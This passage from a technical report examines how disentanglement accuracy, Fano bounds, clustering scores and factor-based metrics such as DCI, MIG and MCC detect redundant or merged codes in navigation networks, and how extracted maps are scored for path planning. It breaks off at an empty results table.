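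| Row | Column | Exclusive-or |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |

Any two of the indices determine the third, but one index alone doesn't help predict either of the others. Comparing the bottlenecks two at a time would therefore show no dependence between them.

Logistic regression can only add up separate weights for the other two indices. Suppose that it has to predict the exclusive-or. Let $a_r$ be the evidence for the value 1 that comes from the row and $b_c$ the evidence that comes from the column, so that the classifier chooses 1 if $a_r + b_c$ is positive and 0 if it is negative. To be right on all four squares it would need

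$$a_0 + b_0 < 0, \qquad a_1 + b_1 < 0, \qquad a_0 + b_1 > 0, \qquad a_1 + b_0 > 0.$$

The first two conditions together require $a_0 + a_1 + b_0 + b_1$ to be negative, and the last two require the same sum to be positive. No choice of weights satisfies all four, so the classifier can be right on at most three squares.

Training does not normally achieve even that, because it minimises the logarithmic loss, not the number of errors. When the four squares are equally common, raising any weight from zero helps on one square and hurts equally on another. The loss is therefore lowest when all the evidence is zero, and the classifier gives both values a probability of 50% and chooses between them at random. Small imbalances in a finite set of walks can move the accuracy to 25% or 75%, but the two are equally likely, so the expected accuracy stays at 50%. The same argument applies when the target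 is the row or the column, so disentanglement accuracy is 50% for three completely redundant bottlenecks.

In the example by Zollikofer and colleagues, one feature is the sum of the others, so a linear predictor would find the dependence. A linear predictor fails here, and the classifier has to use combinations of indices. A small neural network is more practical than a separate input for every combination, because three lists of 1,000 codes have $10^9$ combinations.

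A better classifier could only find more redundancy, so the classifier's limits don't affect the high scores of Dedieu and colleagues. But if someone redesigned the network and obtained a low score, it would show only that no simple additive relation between the indices remained, not that the indices were independent.

### From accuracy to bits

Accuracy is an imprecise measure of redundancy because errors can leave different amounts of uncertainty. When the classifier is wrong, the correct index may be one of two plausible candidates or any of 999 others. Information theory measures this uncertainty by entropy, the average number of bits needed to specify a value. If $X$ is the index of one bottleneck and $Y$ is the set of indices of the others, the conditional entropy $H(X \mid Y)$ is the average number of bits still needed to specify $X$ once $Y$ is known.

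Fano's inequality limits the conditional entropy in terms of the error rate $P_e$ of any guess based on $Y$. In bits, as *A New Approach of Deriving Bounds between Entropy and Error* (2013) gives it, the bound is

$$H(X \mid Y) \le h(P_e) + P_e \log_2(K-1),$$

with

$$h(p) = -p \log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p).$$

The short proof in *Quantum information theory* splits the uncertainty into two parts. The first is whether the guess is correct, which has an entropy of at most $h(P_e)$ bits. The second arises only when the guess is wrong, which happens with probability $P_e$. Identifying the right value among the other $K-1$ then takes at most $\log_2(K-1)$ bits.

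For the 2D rooms, the score of 84.99% means an error rate of 0.1501. With $K = 1000$, the bound is

$$0.610 + 0.1501 \times 9.964 \approx 2.1 \text{ bits}.$$

The score of 94.02% for in-context learning gives an upper bound of about 0.92 bits on the conditional entropy, and the score of 99.06% for the 3D rooms gives about 0.17 bits. An index that used all 1,000 codes equally often would have an entropy of 9.97 bits. Each score is an average over four bottlenecks, which may have different error rates. The bound computed from the average error rate still applies to the average conditional entropy, because the right-hand side of the inequality is concave in $P_e$.

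The actual amounts are probably smaller. They reach the bound only if a wrong guess leaves the other 999 codes all equally likely, but a bottleneck that makes errors may well switch between a few nearby entries. If the right code were one of four equally likely alternatives whenever the classifier was wrong, the limit for the 2D rooms would fall from 2.1 to 0.91 bits. If each bottleneck used only 300 codes and the errors were unrestricted, the limit would be about 1.8 bits.

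The error rate also gives a lower bound on the conditional entropy, but only if the classifier is the best possible predictor. Sason and Verdú list a result that the smallest possible error rate is at most half the conditional entropy in bits. If logistic regression were the best possible predictor in the 2D rooms, each index would on average retain at least 0.30 bits that the others lack. This lower bound can fail for an ordinary trained classifier. In the exclusive-or example, the classifier is wrong half the time, which would suggest at least one missing bit, but the other two indices fully determine the third. Fano's bound holds for any classifier, however poor.

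### Why the redundant share remains unknown

It is tempting to turn these bounds into a percentage, such as "79% of each index is redundant". The redundant share of an index is

$$\frac{H(X) - H(X \mid Y)}{H(X)},$$

where the numerator, the mutual information between $X$ and $Y$, is the number of bits that the other indices provide. Fano's inequality limits $H(X \mid Y)$ but does not give $H(X)$, the entropy of the index before anything else is known.

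Scarlett and Cevher (2019), in *An Introductory Guide to Fano's Inequality with Applications in Statistical Estimation*, make the role of this prior uncertainty explicit. They state the inequality for a quantity with $m$ equally likely values, whose entropy is $\log_2 m$ bits. Errors can be rare only if the guess reveals nearly all of that entropy. In bits, their formula can be rearranged to

$$I(X;Y) \ge (1-P_e)\log_2 m - 1,$$

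where $I(X;Y)$ is the mutual information. For 1,000 equally used codes and an accuracy of 84.99%, the other indices must provide at least 7.5 of the 9.97 bits. This version is slightly looser than the full inequality, which gives 7.9 bits, or 79%. Either result depends on the assumption that the codes are equally common, and the counts from the network with one bottleneck suggest that they are not.

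If an index had only 4 bits of entropy, a limit of 2.1 missing bits would guarantee a redundant share of just 47%. If it had 2.1 bits, the same limit would guarantee nothing. An index that shows one code at 84.99% of moments and spreads the remaining 15.01% evenly over the other 999 codes has exactly this entropy, which is the value of Fano's bound. A classifier that always guesses the common code is right 84.99% of the time, and if the index is independent of the other bottlenecks, its redundant share is zero. The 2D networks predict too well to consist of four such independent bottlenecks, but their disentanglement accuracy alone does not rule this out.

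The two-by-two room shows how little the score determines. Three of its codes have a score of 50%:

- With row and column, each index has 1 bit of entropy and the other provides none of it, so the redundant share is zero.
- With position plus noise, each index has 3 bits and the other provides the 2 bits that identify the position, so the share is two thirds.
- With row, column and exclusive-or, each index has 1 bit and the other two provide all of it, so the share is 100%.

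The missing entropies would be easy to obtain. Step one of the metric already records every code tuple. With 819,200 test moments and at most 1,000 codes in each list, counting how often each code occurs would give a good estimate of $H(X)$. Dedieu and colleagues do not report these counts for the networks with four bottlenecks. If they did, Fano's inequality would give a lower limit on the redundant share in each experiment, though an exact value would still require an estimate of $H(X \mid Y)$.

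## Measures that compare codes with known states, tested on codes built to be redundant

In a simulated room, the experimenter knows which square the agent is on at every step. Several standard scores compare this record with the record of active codes. Some treat each code, or each whole code tuple, as a single label for a state. Others compare the parts of a tuple with separate factors, such as the row and the column. To test the factor-based scores, researchers have built representations by hand, so they knew in advance which factors each one duplicated, mixed or left out.

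### Scores for indivisible codes

The simplest scores come from the evaluation of clustering, where a researcher compares groups found by an algorithm with known classes. Let $p(q,k)$ be the share of moments at which the agent is on square $q$ while code $k$ is active. Purity is the accuracy of a decoder that names, for each code, the square on which that code is most often active:

$$\text{purity} = \sum_k \max_q \, p(q,k).$$

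Homogeneity and completeness use entropy instead of accuracy. With $Q$ for the square and $C$ for the code,

$$\text{homogeneity} = 1 - \frac{H(Q \mid C)}{H(Q)}, \qquad \text{completeness} = 1 - \frac{H(C \mid Q)}{H(C)}.$$

Homogeneity is 1 if each code corresponds to only one square, and it falls when different squares share a code. Completeness is 1 if each square has only one code, and it falls when a square has several. The V-measure is the harmonic mean of the two, $2hc/(h+c)$, where $h$ is homogeneity and $c$ is completeness.

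One-to-one accuracy is stricter than purity. It pairs each square with at most one code and each code with at most one square, using the pairs that cover the largest share of moments. Moments with any other combination of square and code count as errors.

Suppose the agent is equally likely to be on any of four squares, and the network has two codes for each square and uses them equally often. The square has an entropy of 2 bits and the code has 3. The code determines the square, so $H(Q \mid C) = 0$, and both purity and homogeneity are 1. Knowing the square leaves two equally likely codes, so $H(C \mid Q) = 1$ bit and completeness is $1 - 1/3$, or 0.67. The V-measure is 0.8. A one-to-one assignment can match only four of the eight codes to squares, and each code is active an eighth of the time, so its accuracy is 50% even though a decoder can recover the square perfectly from the code.

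The opposite fault is a network with only two codes, each of which covers two of the four squares.

| Network | Purity | Homogeneity | Completeness | V-measure | One-to-one accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eight codes, two for each square | 100% | 1 | 0.67 | 0.80 | 50% |
| Two codes, each for two squares | 50% | 0.50 | 1 | 0.67 | 50% |

One-to-one accuracy is the same in both cases, even though a map with eight nodes would be accurate but too large, and a map with two nodes would be wrong. It measures how far the codes are from a perfect match but does not show which fault caused the mismatch. Homogeneity and completeness do show this, so reporting them separately is better than combining them in the V-measure.

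All of these scores weight codes by how often they occur. If each square had one code for 99% of visits and another for the remaining 1%, half of the codes would be surplus, but completeness would be 0.96 and one-to-one accuracy 99%. This weighting is reasonable for judging how the network behaves on a typical step, but predicting how many unnecessary nodes a map will have also requires counting the codes.

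Purity can also be high just because there are many codes. If a network produced a new code at each of the 819,200 moments in the test walks of Dedieu and colleagues, every code would occur on exactly one square, so purity and homogeneity would be 1. Completeness would be about 0.42 if the agent visited the 300 squares equally often. Code tuples carry this risk because so many are possible that a large share may occur only once. Matching codes to squares on one set of walks and measuring accuracy on another solves this problem, provided that codes absent from the first set count as errors.

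The agent cannot locate itself in the first steps of each walk, which lowers the purity of even an ideal network. Excluding those steps makes the scores easier to interpret.

### Whole tuples in the two-by-two room

The same scores distinguish most of the five codes for the two-by-two room, which disentanglement accuracy could not do. In each row of the table, the pair of indices counts as one code.

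| Contents of the two bottlenecks | Disentanglement accuracy | Purity | Homogeneity | Completeness | One-to-one accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row and column | 50% | 100% | 1 | 1 | 100% |
| Position twice | 100% | 100% | 1 | 1 | 100% |
| Colour twice | 100% | 50% | 0.5 | 1 | 50% |
| Coin flips | 50% | 25% | 0 | 0 | 25% |
| Position plus noise | 50% | 100% | 1 | 0.5 | 25% |

Low homogeneity shows that the colour code merges squares, and low completeness shows the surplus tuples in position plus noise. One-to-one accuracy alone would be misleading, because it is 25% both for position plus noise, from which a decoder can always recover the square, and for coin flips, which contain no information about the room.

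The only two codes with identical scores are "row and column" and "position twice". Both assign exactly one tuple to every square, so a score that treats tuples as indivisible does not reflect whether their parts are independent, as in the first code, or copies, as in the second. Detecting that difference using the true states requires comparing each part with each factor.

### Scores for codes with several parts

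Most factor-based scores come from research on networks that compress images into a short list of numbers. The scores compare $d$ true factors with $m$ code parts, each usually a single number. Carbonneau and colleagues describe how to compute the best-known scores.

The beta-VAE score uses pairs of examples that share the value of one randomly chosen factor. It averages the absolute difference between the two codes in each pair, part by part, over a batch of pairs. The score is the accuracy of a linear classifier that predicts the shared factor from this average. If a part of the code describes only the row, its difference is zero whenever the row is the shared factor, which can help the classifier identify that factor.

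The FactorVAE score also fixes one factor in each batch and lets the others vary. It divides each part of the code by its standard deviation over the whole dataset and finds the part that varies least within the batch. A majority vote over many batches links each part to the factor most often fixed when that part varied least. The score is the share of batches in which these links correctly identify the fixed factor.

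The mutual information gap, or MIG, measures how many bits each part provides about a factor $v$. If $z_\star$ is the most informative part and $z_\circ$ the second most informative, the score for that factor is

$$\text{MIG}(v) = \frac{I(v; z_\star) - I(v; z_\circ)}{H(v)},$$

and the overall score is the average over factors.

DCI consists of three scores, for disentanglement, completeness and informativeness, which correspond to modularity, compactness and explicitness. One trains a predictor for each factor on all parts of the code together and extracts $R_{ij}$, the importance of part $i$ for predicting factor $j$. Disentanglement depends on how each part's importance is spread over the factors, and completeness on how each factor's importance is spread over the parts:

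$$D_i = 1 - \frac{H(R_{i1}, \dots, R_{id})}{\log d}, \qquad C_j = 1 - \frac{H(R_{1j}, \dots, R_{mj})}{\log m}.$$

Here $H$ is the entropy of the importances after rescaling them to sum to 1. Disentanglement averages $D_i$ over the parts, giving more weight to the more important ones, and completeness averages $C_j$ over the factors. Informativeness is based on the predictors' errors.

Two different scores are called completeness, and each corresponds to a different meaning of "redundant". The clustering score falls when one state has several codes (surplus codes), while the DCI score falls when several parts of the same code describe one factor (redundancy between parts).

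The mean correlation coefficient, or MCC, pairs every factor with a different part and averages the strength of the correlations:

$$\text{MCC} = \frac{1}{d} \max_{\pi} \sum_{j=1}^{d} \left| \operatorname{corr}\left(z_j, \hat{z}_{\pi(j)}\right) \right|,$$

where $z_j$ is a factor, $\hat{z}_i$ is a part of the code, and $\pi$ ranges over all one-to-one pairings.

### A factor stored twice

Carbonneau and colleagues tested redundant codes, including some with exact copies. One representation contains each of four angles twice, and another contains each of two angles four times. A third stores each of four angles as its sine and cosine, which describe the same factor without being copies.

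| Score | Sine and cosine | Two copies | Four copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| beta-VAE | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| FactorVAE | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| MIG | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| DCI disentanglement (random forest) | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| DCI completeness (random forest) | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.4 |
| DCI completeness (lasso) | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| DCI informativeness (random forest) | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

Adding a second copy of a factor to the code does not change the beta-VAE and FactorVAE scores, because both copies stay constant when the factor does and the classifier can identify the factor from either one. It does not change MCC either, because MCC pairs each factor with only one of the copies.

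MIG for a factor falls to zero once the code contains one exact copy of the part most informative about that factor, because the top two parts then provide the same number of bits about it. More copies cannot lower MIG further, so it does not measure the amount of duplication.

DCI completeness does vary with the number of copies. If a predictor divides its importance equally among $c$ copies of a factor, the formula gives

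$$C = 1 - \frac{\log c}{\log m}.$$

Both representations with copies have eight parts, so the expected values are 0.67 for two copies and 0.33 for four, close to the measured 0.7 and 0.4. Completeness under this formula also depends on the length of the code. If each factor is stored twice, completeness is 0.50 with two factors and 0.81 with twenty. Comparing completeness is therefore safer between codes of the same length.

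The result also depends on the predictor. Lasso, a linear regression with a penalty that pushes unnecessary weights to zero, keeps one copy and discards the other, so completeness stays at 1.0. Carbonneau and colleagues recommend DCI with a random forest, which combines many decision trees, as the best all-round choice, although it is slow to compute and its settings need careful tuning.

In the two-by-two room, MIG distinguishes the row-and-column code from the position-twice code. It is 1 for row and column, because each factor has one bottleneck that fully reveals it and one that reveals nothing about it. For position twice, either bottleneck reveals both factors, so the gap is zero. But the gap is also zero for colour twice, coin flips and position plus noise. A code with a MIG of zero may therefore match tuples to squares perfectly, merge squares, or carry no information at all.

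A perfect score can also be uninformative. In another test, Carbonneau and colleagues mixed neighbouring factors in increasing proportions, until each part of the code was an equal mix of two factors. The beta-VAE score stayed perfect throughout, because the classifier could recognise each factor by its combination of parts.

### Duplicated factors in mixed parts

A second set of constructed codes gives less consistent results. Zhang and Sugiyama (*Enriching Disentanglement*, 2023) used three factors with eleven values each and defined a series of codes with typical faults. They focus mainly on modularity, and group the numbers in the code into three parts, one meant for each factor. Four of their codes are relevant here. The last column gives one of the paper's own modularity scores, based on how much a part varies while its factor stays fixed.

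| Code | Contents of the three parts | beta-VAE | FactorVAE | MIG | DCI disentanglement | DCI completeness | Modularity by variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duplicate | Factors 1, 2, 3; factors 1, 2, 3; factor 3 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.59 | 0.67 |
| Complement | Factors 2, 3; factors 1, 3; factors 1, 2 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.63 | 0.55 |
| Misalignment | Factor 2; factor 3; factor 1 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.74 |
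| Redundancy | Factor 1 and its negative; factor 2; factor 3 | 1.00 | 0.33 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.93 | 1.00 |

Four of the seven numbers in the "Duplicate" code are copies of the other three. Five established scores, including DCI informativeness, are still 1.00. Only DCI completeness falls, to 0.59, which is close to the 0.57 that equal use of the copies would give.

The "duplicate" code has a perfect DCI disentanglement score because the calculation treats its seven numbers separately, and each number describes one factor. The code is not modular at the level of parts, since two of its three parts contain all three factors. The choice of unit also matters for a discrete bottleneck. It returns one index, so an index for the whole position cannot be split into a row number and a column number to improve the score.

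The "redundancy" code duplicates only one factor and keeps both versions in the same part. All the modularity scores in the paper are 1.00 for this code, as intended, because modularity allows several numbers to describe one factor. If the predictor used both versions equally, DCI completeness would be 0.83. The reported 0.93 suggests that the predictor relied mainly on one, a milder form of what happened with lasso.

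The MIG score of 1.00 does not match the metric's definition. Exact copies leave no gap between the two most informative dimensions, so "duplicate" should score 0. "Redundancy" should score 0.67 because only one of its three factors has a second version. Carbonneau and colleagues obtained 0.0 when every factor had a copy, and their result is the better guide because it agrees with the definition.

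The FactorVAE scores are also surprising. "Misalignment" contains only the three factors in a different order, yet it scores 0.00, although a majority vote would make the order irrelevant. The scores were probably computed without the vote, by requiring that factor 1 correspond to the first number in the code, factor 2 to the second, and factor 3 to the third. This would produce all four values in the table. In "redundancy", the negative of factor 1 takes the second place and pushes the other two factors out of position, so only one factor in three matches. The score of 0.33 is therefore weak evidence that FactorVAE penalises duplication, and Carbonneau and colleagues found that it does not.

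Zhang and Sugiyama's modularity score also requires a fixed pairing of parts and factors, which is why "misalignment" scores 0.74. They note that finding the right pairing is an open problem when the alignment is unknown. The alignment would be unknown for the four interchangeable bottlenecks of Dedieu and colleagues.

The paper also offers a direct test for merged states. It takes every pair of states and measures how much closer together their codes are than the states themselves:

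$$\max\left(0,\; \operatorname{dist}(y, y') - \operatorname{dist}(m(y), m(y'))\right),$$

where $m(y)$ is the code of state $y$. If the average over pairs is zero, no two states share a code. For discrete codes, one can set each distance to 0 for identical items and 1 for different ones, and the average then becomes the share of pairs of states that the code merges. With continuous codes the measure also falls short of perfect when nothing is merged. Multiplying all three factors by 0.01 keeps every state distinct, but the average version, which Zhang and Sugiyama rescale so that 1 is perfect, drops to 0.49.

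### Leaving out one part of the code

Mahon, Shah and Lukasiewicz (2023), in *Correcting Flaws in Common Disentanglement Metrics*, proposed a score that is close to disentanglement accuracy in its procedure but uses the true factors. They first pair each factor with a different neuron, choosing the pairs with the most mutual information overall. A small neural network then learns to predict the factor from all neurons, and another learns to predict it from all except the paired one. The difference in accuracy is the "neuron knockout" score:

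$$\text{NK}_i = \text{Acc}(\text{all neurons}) - \text{Acc}(\text{all except neuron } i).$$

Here the classifier has to predict the factor instead of the missing part. If the code contains an exact copy of the factor elsewhere, removing one copy doesn't change the accuracy, and the score is zero. The accuracy with all neurons separately shows whether the factor can be recovered at all, which distinguishes a code that stores position twice from one that stores nothing. Because the classifier is a neural network that receives all remaining neurons together, it can also find exclusive-or relations.

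The pairing step also addresses the problem that many scores link each factor to its most informative neuron, even if two factors end up with the same one. Mahon and colleagues give the example of images of blue or yellow squares and circles, where one neuron predicts both colour and shape with 75% accuracy and another is pure noise. The usual method would pair both factors with the first neuron. Their companion score, single-neuron classification, measures how accurately each factor can be identified from its paired neuron alone, corrected for chance.

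Researchers disagree about whether duplication should count as a fault. Some definitions of disentanglement only require that each neuron describe one factor, which permits copies. Mahon and colleagues mostly adopt the stronger requirement of one neuron per factor. They argue that without it, someone looking for a factor would have to check all subsets of neurons, and the number of subsets grows exponentially. Carbonneau and colleagues take the opposite view and put modularity above compactness. The two groups differ on what a reader needs from the code, since copies leave the state readable but make it harder to find everything that represents it.

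### Stress tests with known faults

The most extensive tests of these scores are in *Who Guards the Guardians?* (Joshi, Saulus and colleagues, February 2026). The paper studies identifiability, the recovery of true factors up to permitted changes such as a different order or scale, and examines whether high scores show that a network has recovered the factors. Of the 62 papers it reviews from 2020 to 2025, 25 relied on MCC, nine on $R^2$ (the share of the variation in the true factors that a regression can predict from the code) and two on DCI.

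The researchers built codes by sampling true factors and transforming them by known rules, rather than by training networks, so any wrong score had to come from the metric. Unless stated otherwise, each test used five factors and 1,000 samples, and the results were averaged over five random seeds. Some codes only rescaled each factor. Others mixed the factors linearly, dropped some of them, added copies or spread one factor over several numbers. The last type was random numbers unrelated to the factors.

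They then checked the metrics against four requirements, and no metric met all four. A score should not change merely because the true factors are correlated. It should be lower if the code omits independent information, but not if the omitted factor can be calculated from the others. Extra numbers in the code should not change the score, provided that the factors remain equally recoverable. A random code should score about zero.

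### More numbers than factors

A code is overcomplete if it has more numbers than there are factors. When the code had twice as many numbers as factors, with 20 factors and 1,600 samples, the main scores still separated entangled codes from disentangled ones. The problems appeared as the ratio grew. (The description of the experiment lists ratios up to 3, but the paper quotes results for ratios up to 10.)

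Linear mixtures produced false positives. Every number in these codes blends all the factors, so disentanglement should be low however many numbers there are. But DCI disentanglement rose from about 0.42 at a ratio of 1.5 to about 0.80 at a ratio of 10, probably because a large set of random mixtures includes some that one factor dominates, and the predictor relies mostly on those.

MCC gave lower scores to codes that spread a factor over several numbers, even though the factors were still fully recoverable. At a ratio of 2, the code contained the sine and cosine of each factor, and both were needed to recover it. MCC was about 0.85 at that ratio and fell to about 0.65 at a ratio of 10, while DCI disentanglement stayed near 1.0.

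At ratios above 2, these spread-out codes divide the range of a factor into intervals and activate one number at a time. This is nearly the format of a discrete bottleneck written as a one-hot vector. Suppose one bottleneck records the row and another the column in the 15 by 20 room, both without errors. The entry that correlates best with the row number is the one for the first or last row, and its correlation is only 0.43. For the column, the best correlation is 0.38. MCC would therefore be about 0.41 for a perfect code. Using the raw index numbers instead would not help, because they are arbitrary and renumbering them would change the correlations.

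In the paper's detailed results, $R^2$ collapsed on a third type of code, which contains a nonlinear version of each factor along with extra numbers that combine several factors. The summary table also lists $R^2$ as failing the requirement, although one caption describes it as robust to overcompleteness.

Among the overcomplete codes, only those with rescaled copies of each factor left all metrics stable. Joshi and colleagues count this as a success because copies neither add nor remove information about the factors. But metrics that stay stable here can't be used to detect this kind of redundancy between parts. The paper reports DCI disentanglement in these tests but not DCI completeness, which falls when a factor has copies.

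For overcomplete codes, they advise using several metrics and comparing the results with matched-dimension controls, which are codes that have as many numbers as factors. In the linear mixtures, for example, a code with five numbers for five factors is just as entangled as one with fifty, so a large difference in DCI disentanglement must come from the extra numbers. For the networks of Dedieu and colleagues, a suitable control would have two bottlenecks, one for row and one for column. If four bottlenecks scored higher than two, the control would help to show whether the network had learned a better representation or the score was higher only because there were more bottlenecks.

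### Missing and correlated factors

MCC can also be high when a code merges states. When Joshi and colleagues kept only one of ten independent factors, MCC was still 1.0, because it averages over matched pairs and leaves out unmatched factors. By the same calculation, a code that stores only the agent's row would score 1.0 despite merging every square in that row. $R^2$, by contrast, falls roughly in proportion to the number of missing factors.

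The paper is inconsistent about DCI disentanglement in this test. One caption reports a perfect score after nine factors are lost, while another describes a steady decline. A proof in the appendix supports the perfect score for large samples. Factors that no part of the code can predict have almost no importance, so they drop out of the weighted average, though their loss would show in DCI informativeness.

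Correlation between the true factors creates another false positive. In one example from the appendix, the first of three factors has its own number, while the second and third numbers are identical and both equal the sum of the remaining two factors. If $\rho$ is the correlation between those two factors, then

$$\text{MCC} = \frac{1}{3}\left(1 + 2\sqrt{\frac{1+\rho}{2}}\right).$$

This gives an MCC of 0.80 for uncorrelated factors and 0.98 when $\rho = 0.9$. The code is redundant, because it stores the same sum twice, and it merges states, because different pairs of values can have the same sum. The MCC can be high despite both faults. Row and column are uncorrelated in a rectangular room that the agent visits evenly, but they would be correlated in an L-shaped room.

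### Redundancy among the true factors

Joshi and colleagues also report that no current metric detects "multi-factor redundancy", meaning relations between the true factors rather than between parts of the code. Their example is an electrical circuit described by temperature, resistance, current and voltage. Resistance can be calculated from temperature, and voltage is the product of current and resistance. Only two of the four factors vary freely, so a code that stores temperature and current is enough to determine all four.

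The experiments tested whether leaving out a redundant factor lowers a code's scores. When one factor was the cube of another, a code could omit it and still keep both $R^2$ and DCI disentanglement near 1.0, because the predictor could reconstruct it. When the omitted factor depended jointly on two others, the scores fell as if the code had lost independent information.

The colour of a square in the room is such a factor, since row and column together determine it. If someone lists row, column and colour as the true factors, a code for row and column could receive a lower score for omitting colour, even though no information is missing.

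The finding is strongest for metrics that compare one part of the code with one factor, since these can miss a joint relation such as exclusive-or no matter how many samples are used. Regression on the whole code does not have this limit in principle. Current and resistance determine voltage exactly, so a sufficiently flexible predictor with enough data would recover it. The failure of $R^2$ in these experiments therefore reflects the predictors and samples used. The narrower claim in the paper's checklist, that no pairwise metric detects this kind of redundancy, is easier to defend.

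### Random codes and small samples

A score can also be high by chance when the code has many numbers and the sample is small. MCC is computed from the best pairing of numbers with factors, and some random numbers will happen to correlate with a factor. With $m$ numbers and $n$ samples, the expected MCC of a random code is at least of the order of $\sqrt{2 \log m / n}$. The inflation in the experiments was often larger than this formula suggests. MCC was about 0.83 when a random code had as many numbers as there were factors and half as many numbers as there were samples. $R^2$ stayed close to zero throughout.

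Joshi and colleagues consider MCC unreliable once $m/n$ exceeds about 0.1, and advise scoring a random code of the same size as a baseline. A language model with 4,096 internal dimensions and a few hundred labelled samples is far above this threshold, while the rooms of Dedieu and colleagues are far below it. Even with the four indices written as 4,000 one-hot entries, there are about 200 test moments per entry. Successive moments of a walk are not independent, which reduces the effective sample, but chance correlations should still be a minor problem.

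### Rival measures since 2025

The 2026 tests include T-MEX, an alternative metric that Yao and colleagues proposed in 2025, based on tests of conditional independence. Joshi and colleagues say it partly meets the requirements on correlated factors and random codes and fails the other two. In an appendix caption, they describe it as more robust to overcompleteness than other metrics, but not robust enough to pass. T-MEX also returned no value for very small samples.

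*Evaluating the Efficiency of Latent Spaces via the Coupling-Matrix* (2025) proposes a redundancy index that measures overlap between the coordinates of a network's internal representation. Ideally, the off-diagonal entries of the matrix of couplings between coordinates look like random noise, and systematic departures indicate redundancy. The paper reports that the index shows sharp increases in redundancy in overly wide layers, which task accuracy does not show. The index compares coordinates only with one another, so it is more an alternative to disentanglement accuracy than to DCI or MCC.

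A brief search found no published reply to Joshi and colleagues, and the usual scores are still in use despite their criticism. *Towards Identifiable Representations under Misspecified Structure* (2026), which appeared seven months later, uses MCC to evaluate the recovery of individual factors and $R^2$ for the approximate recovery of groups of factors. That choice may be sound, because according to the checklist of Joshi and colleagues, MCC, $R^2$ and DCI disentanglement are reliable when the factors are independent and the code has exactly as many numbers as factors.

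### Labels and learned codes

Constructed codes let researchers tell a bad metric from a bad representation. When Zhang and Sugiyama applied their scores to trained image networks, they pointed out that a poor result could come from the learning method, the dataset or the metric. But a constructed code usually has one clearly defined fault, while a trained network might at once merge a few squares, have surplus codes for others and store part of the position twice. Joshi and colleagues list learned representations as future work. Their tests also exclude discrete factors and codes with a random element, so they do not directly cover a network that assigns indices to squares.

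The choice of metric also seems to matter for trained networks. Carbonneau and colleagues trained image networks with 36 combinations of settings on each of two datasets and ranked them by every score. The rankings often agreed only weakly, and some pairs of scores gave nearly opposite rankings. Selecting a network by one score could easily have led to a different choice than selecting by another, even when both scores were supposed to measure the same property.

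All the measures that compare codes with states or factors also depend on labels. A simulator provides the agent's square directly, but recordings of a real environment may have no agreed list of states. Even in a simulator, the scores depend on whether the labels include the agent's heading. Suppose a network in the two-by-two room has a separate code for each combination of square and heading, and the agent faces all four directions equally often. Every clustering score is perfect if the labels include both square and heading, but if they include only the square, completeness is 0.5 and one-to-one accuracy is 25%, the same as for position plus noise.

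## Evidence from extracted maps and path planning

Researchers can also test latent codes by navigating with them. If the codes match the squares of a room, a route planned from code to code should work in the room. Dedieu and colleagues built their network for this purpose, and the routes revealed merged states that barely affected its predictions.

### From codes to a map

The map is a graph with codes as nodes and moves as edges. To build it, Dedieu and colleagues run the trained network over many walks and count the transitions. Let $C_{ijk}$ be the number of times that action $j$ leads from code $i$ to code $k$, and let $c^*$ be the largest of these counts. For each pair of codes they take the most frequent action $j^*$, and they draw an edge if

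$$C_{ij^*k} \ge 0.1\, c^*.$$

With four bottlenecks, the full procedure has five steps:

1. Collect all code tuples from the walks, and treat two tuples as the same if at most one of their four indices differs.
2. Count the transitions between the resulting groups and drop the rare ones.
3. Keep only nodes with at least two incoming and two outgoing neighbours.
4. Merge nodes that have exactly the same neighbours.
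5. Assign each discarded tuple to the remaining node whose transitions are most like its own.

None of these steps uses the agent's true position.

Merging similar tuples works for redundant codes but not for factored ones, where a change in one index can mean a different square. If one bottleneck encodes the row, another encodes the column, and the other two never change, the procedure merges the whole room into one node.

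Storing the row twice and the column twice is still not enough to keep different squares separate. The squares (1, 5) and (2, 5) would have the tuples (1, 1, 5, 5) and (2, 2, 5, 5). If one index is wrong and (1, 2, 5, 5) appears in the data, it is one index away from both tuples and joins them. To prevent this, tuples for different squares must differ in at least three indices, the usual condition for a code that corrects single errors.

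Surplus codes can also damage the map, because they split the count for each move across several links. If each square had one code and the agent visited all squares equally often, every move from every square would occur about 680 times in the training walks, and the threshold would be about 68. If two neighbouring squares instead had four codes each and the network picked among them at random, each of the sixteen links between their codes would occur about 43 times. This is below the threshold, so the map would lose the connection between the squares. Merging nodes with identical neighbours repairs simpler cases, such as one square with two codes that lead to the same places. Merging is safe in the 15 by 20 room, where no two squares have the same neighbours, but in a two-by-two room it could merge opposite corners, which have the same neighbours.

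### How to score a map

For each planning problem, Dedieu and colleagues take a test walk of 400 observations. The start is the agent's position at step 50 and the target is its position at step 350. The 300 moves that the agent made in between serve as a fallback route. Standard graph software then looks for the shortest route on the extracted map. They report four measures:

- Next-observation accuracy is the share of observations in the test walks that the network predicts correctly.
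- The share of problems improved is the percentage of 200 problems for which the proposed moves lead to the target in the real room and are fewer than in the fallback route.
- The path-length ratio divides the length of a successful route by that of the shortest possible one.
- Normalized graph edit distance compares the extracted map with the true one.

Graph edit distance (GED) is the lowest cost of turning one graph into another by adding, removing or changing nodes and edges. With $G_1$ and $G_2$ for the two maps and $\emptyset$ for an empty graph, the normalized version is

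$$\frac{\text{GED}(G_1, G_2)}{\text{GED}(G_1, \emptyset) + \text{GED}(G_2, \emptyset)}.$$

It is 0 for identical maps and cannot exceed 1. An exact calculation would take too long, so the researchers use the best approximation that a program finds in 15 minutes. To speed up the search, they match each node to the square where it is most often active. A node that merges two squares therefore counts as only one of them, and the error shows only in the node's edges and in the missing node for the other square.

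The path-length ratio covers only problems where the planner improved on the fallback, so a poor map can have a perfect ratio if it solves just a few easy problems. The fallback is also easy to beat, because the shortest routes average about 11 moves and nearly any valid route is shorter than the fallback's 300.

### Accurate predictions and failed routes

In the rooms with four colours, all the networks predict about equally well, but their success at planning ranges from almost none to almost complete.

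| Network | Next-observation accuracy | Problems improved | Path-length ratio | Graph distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
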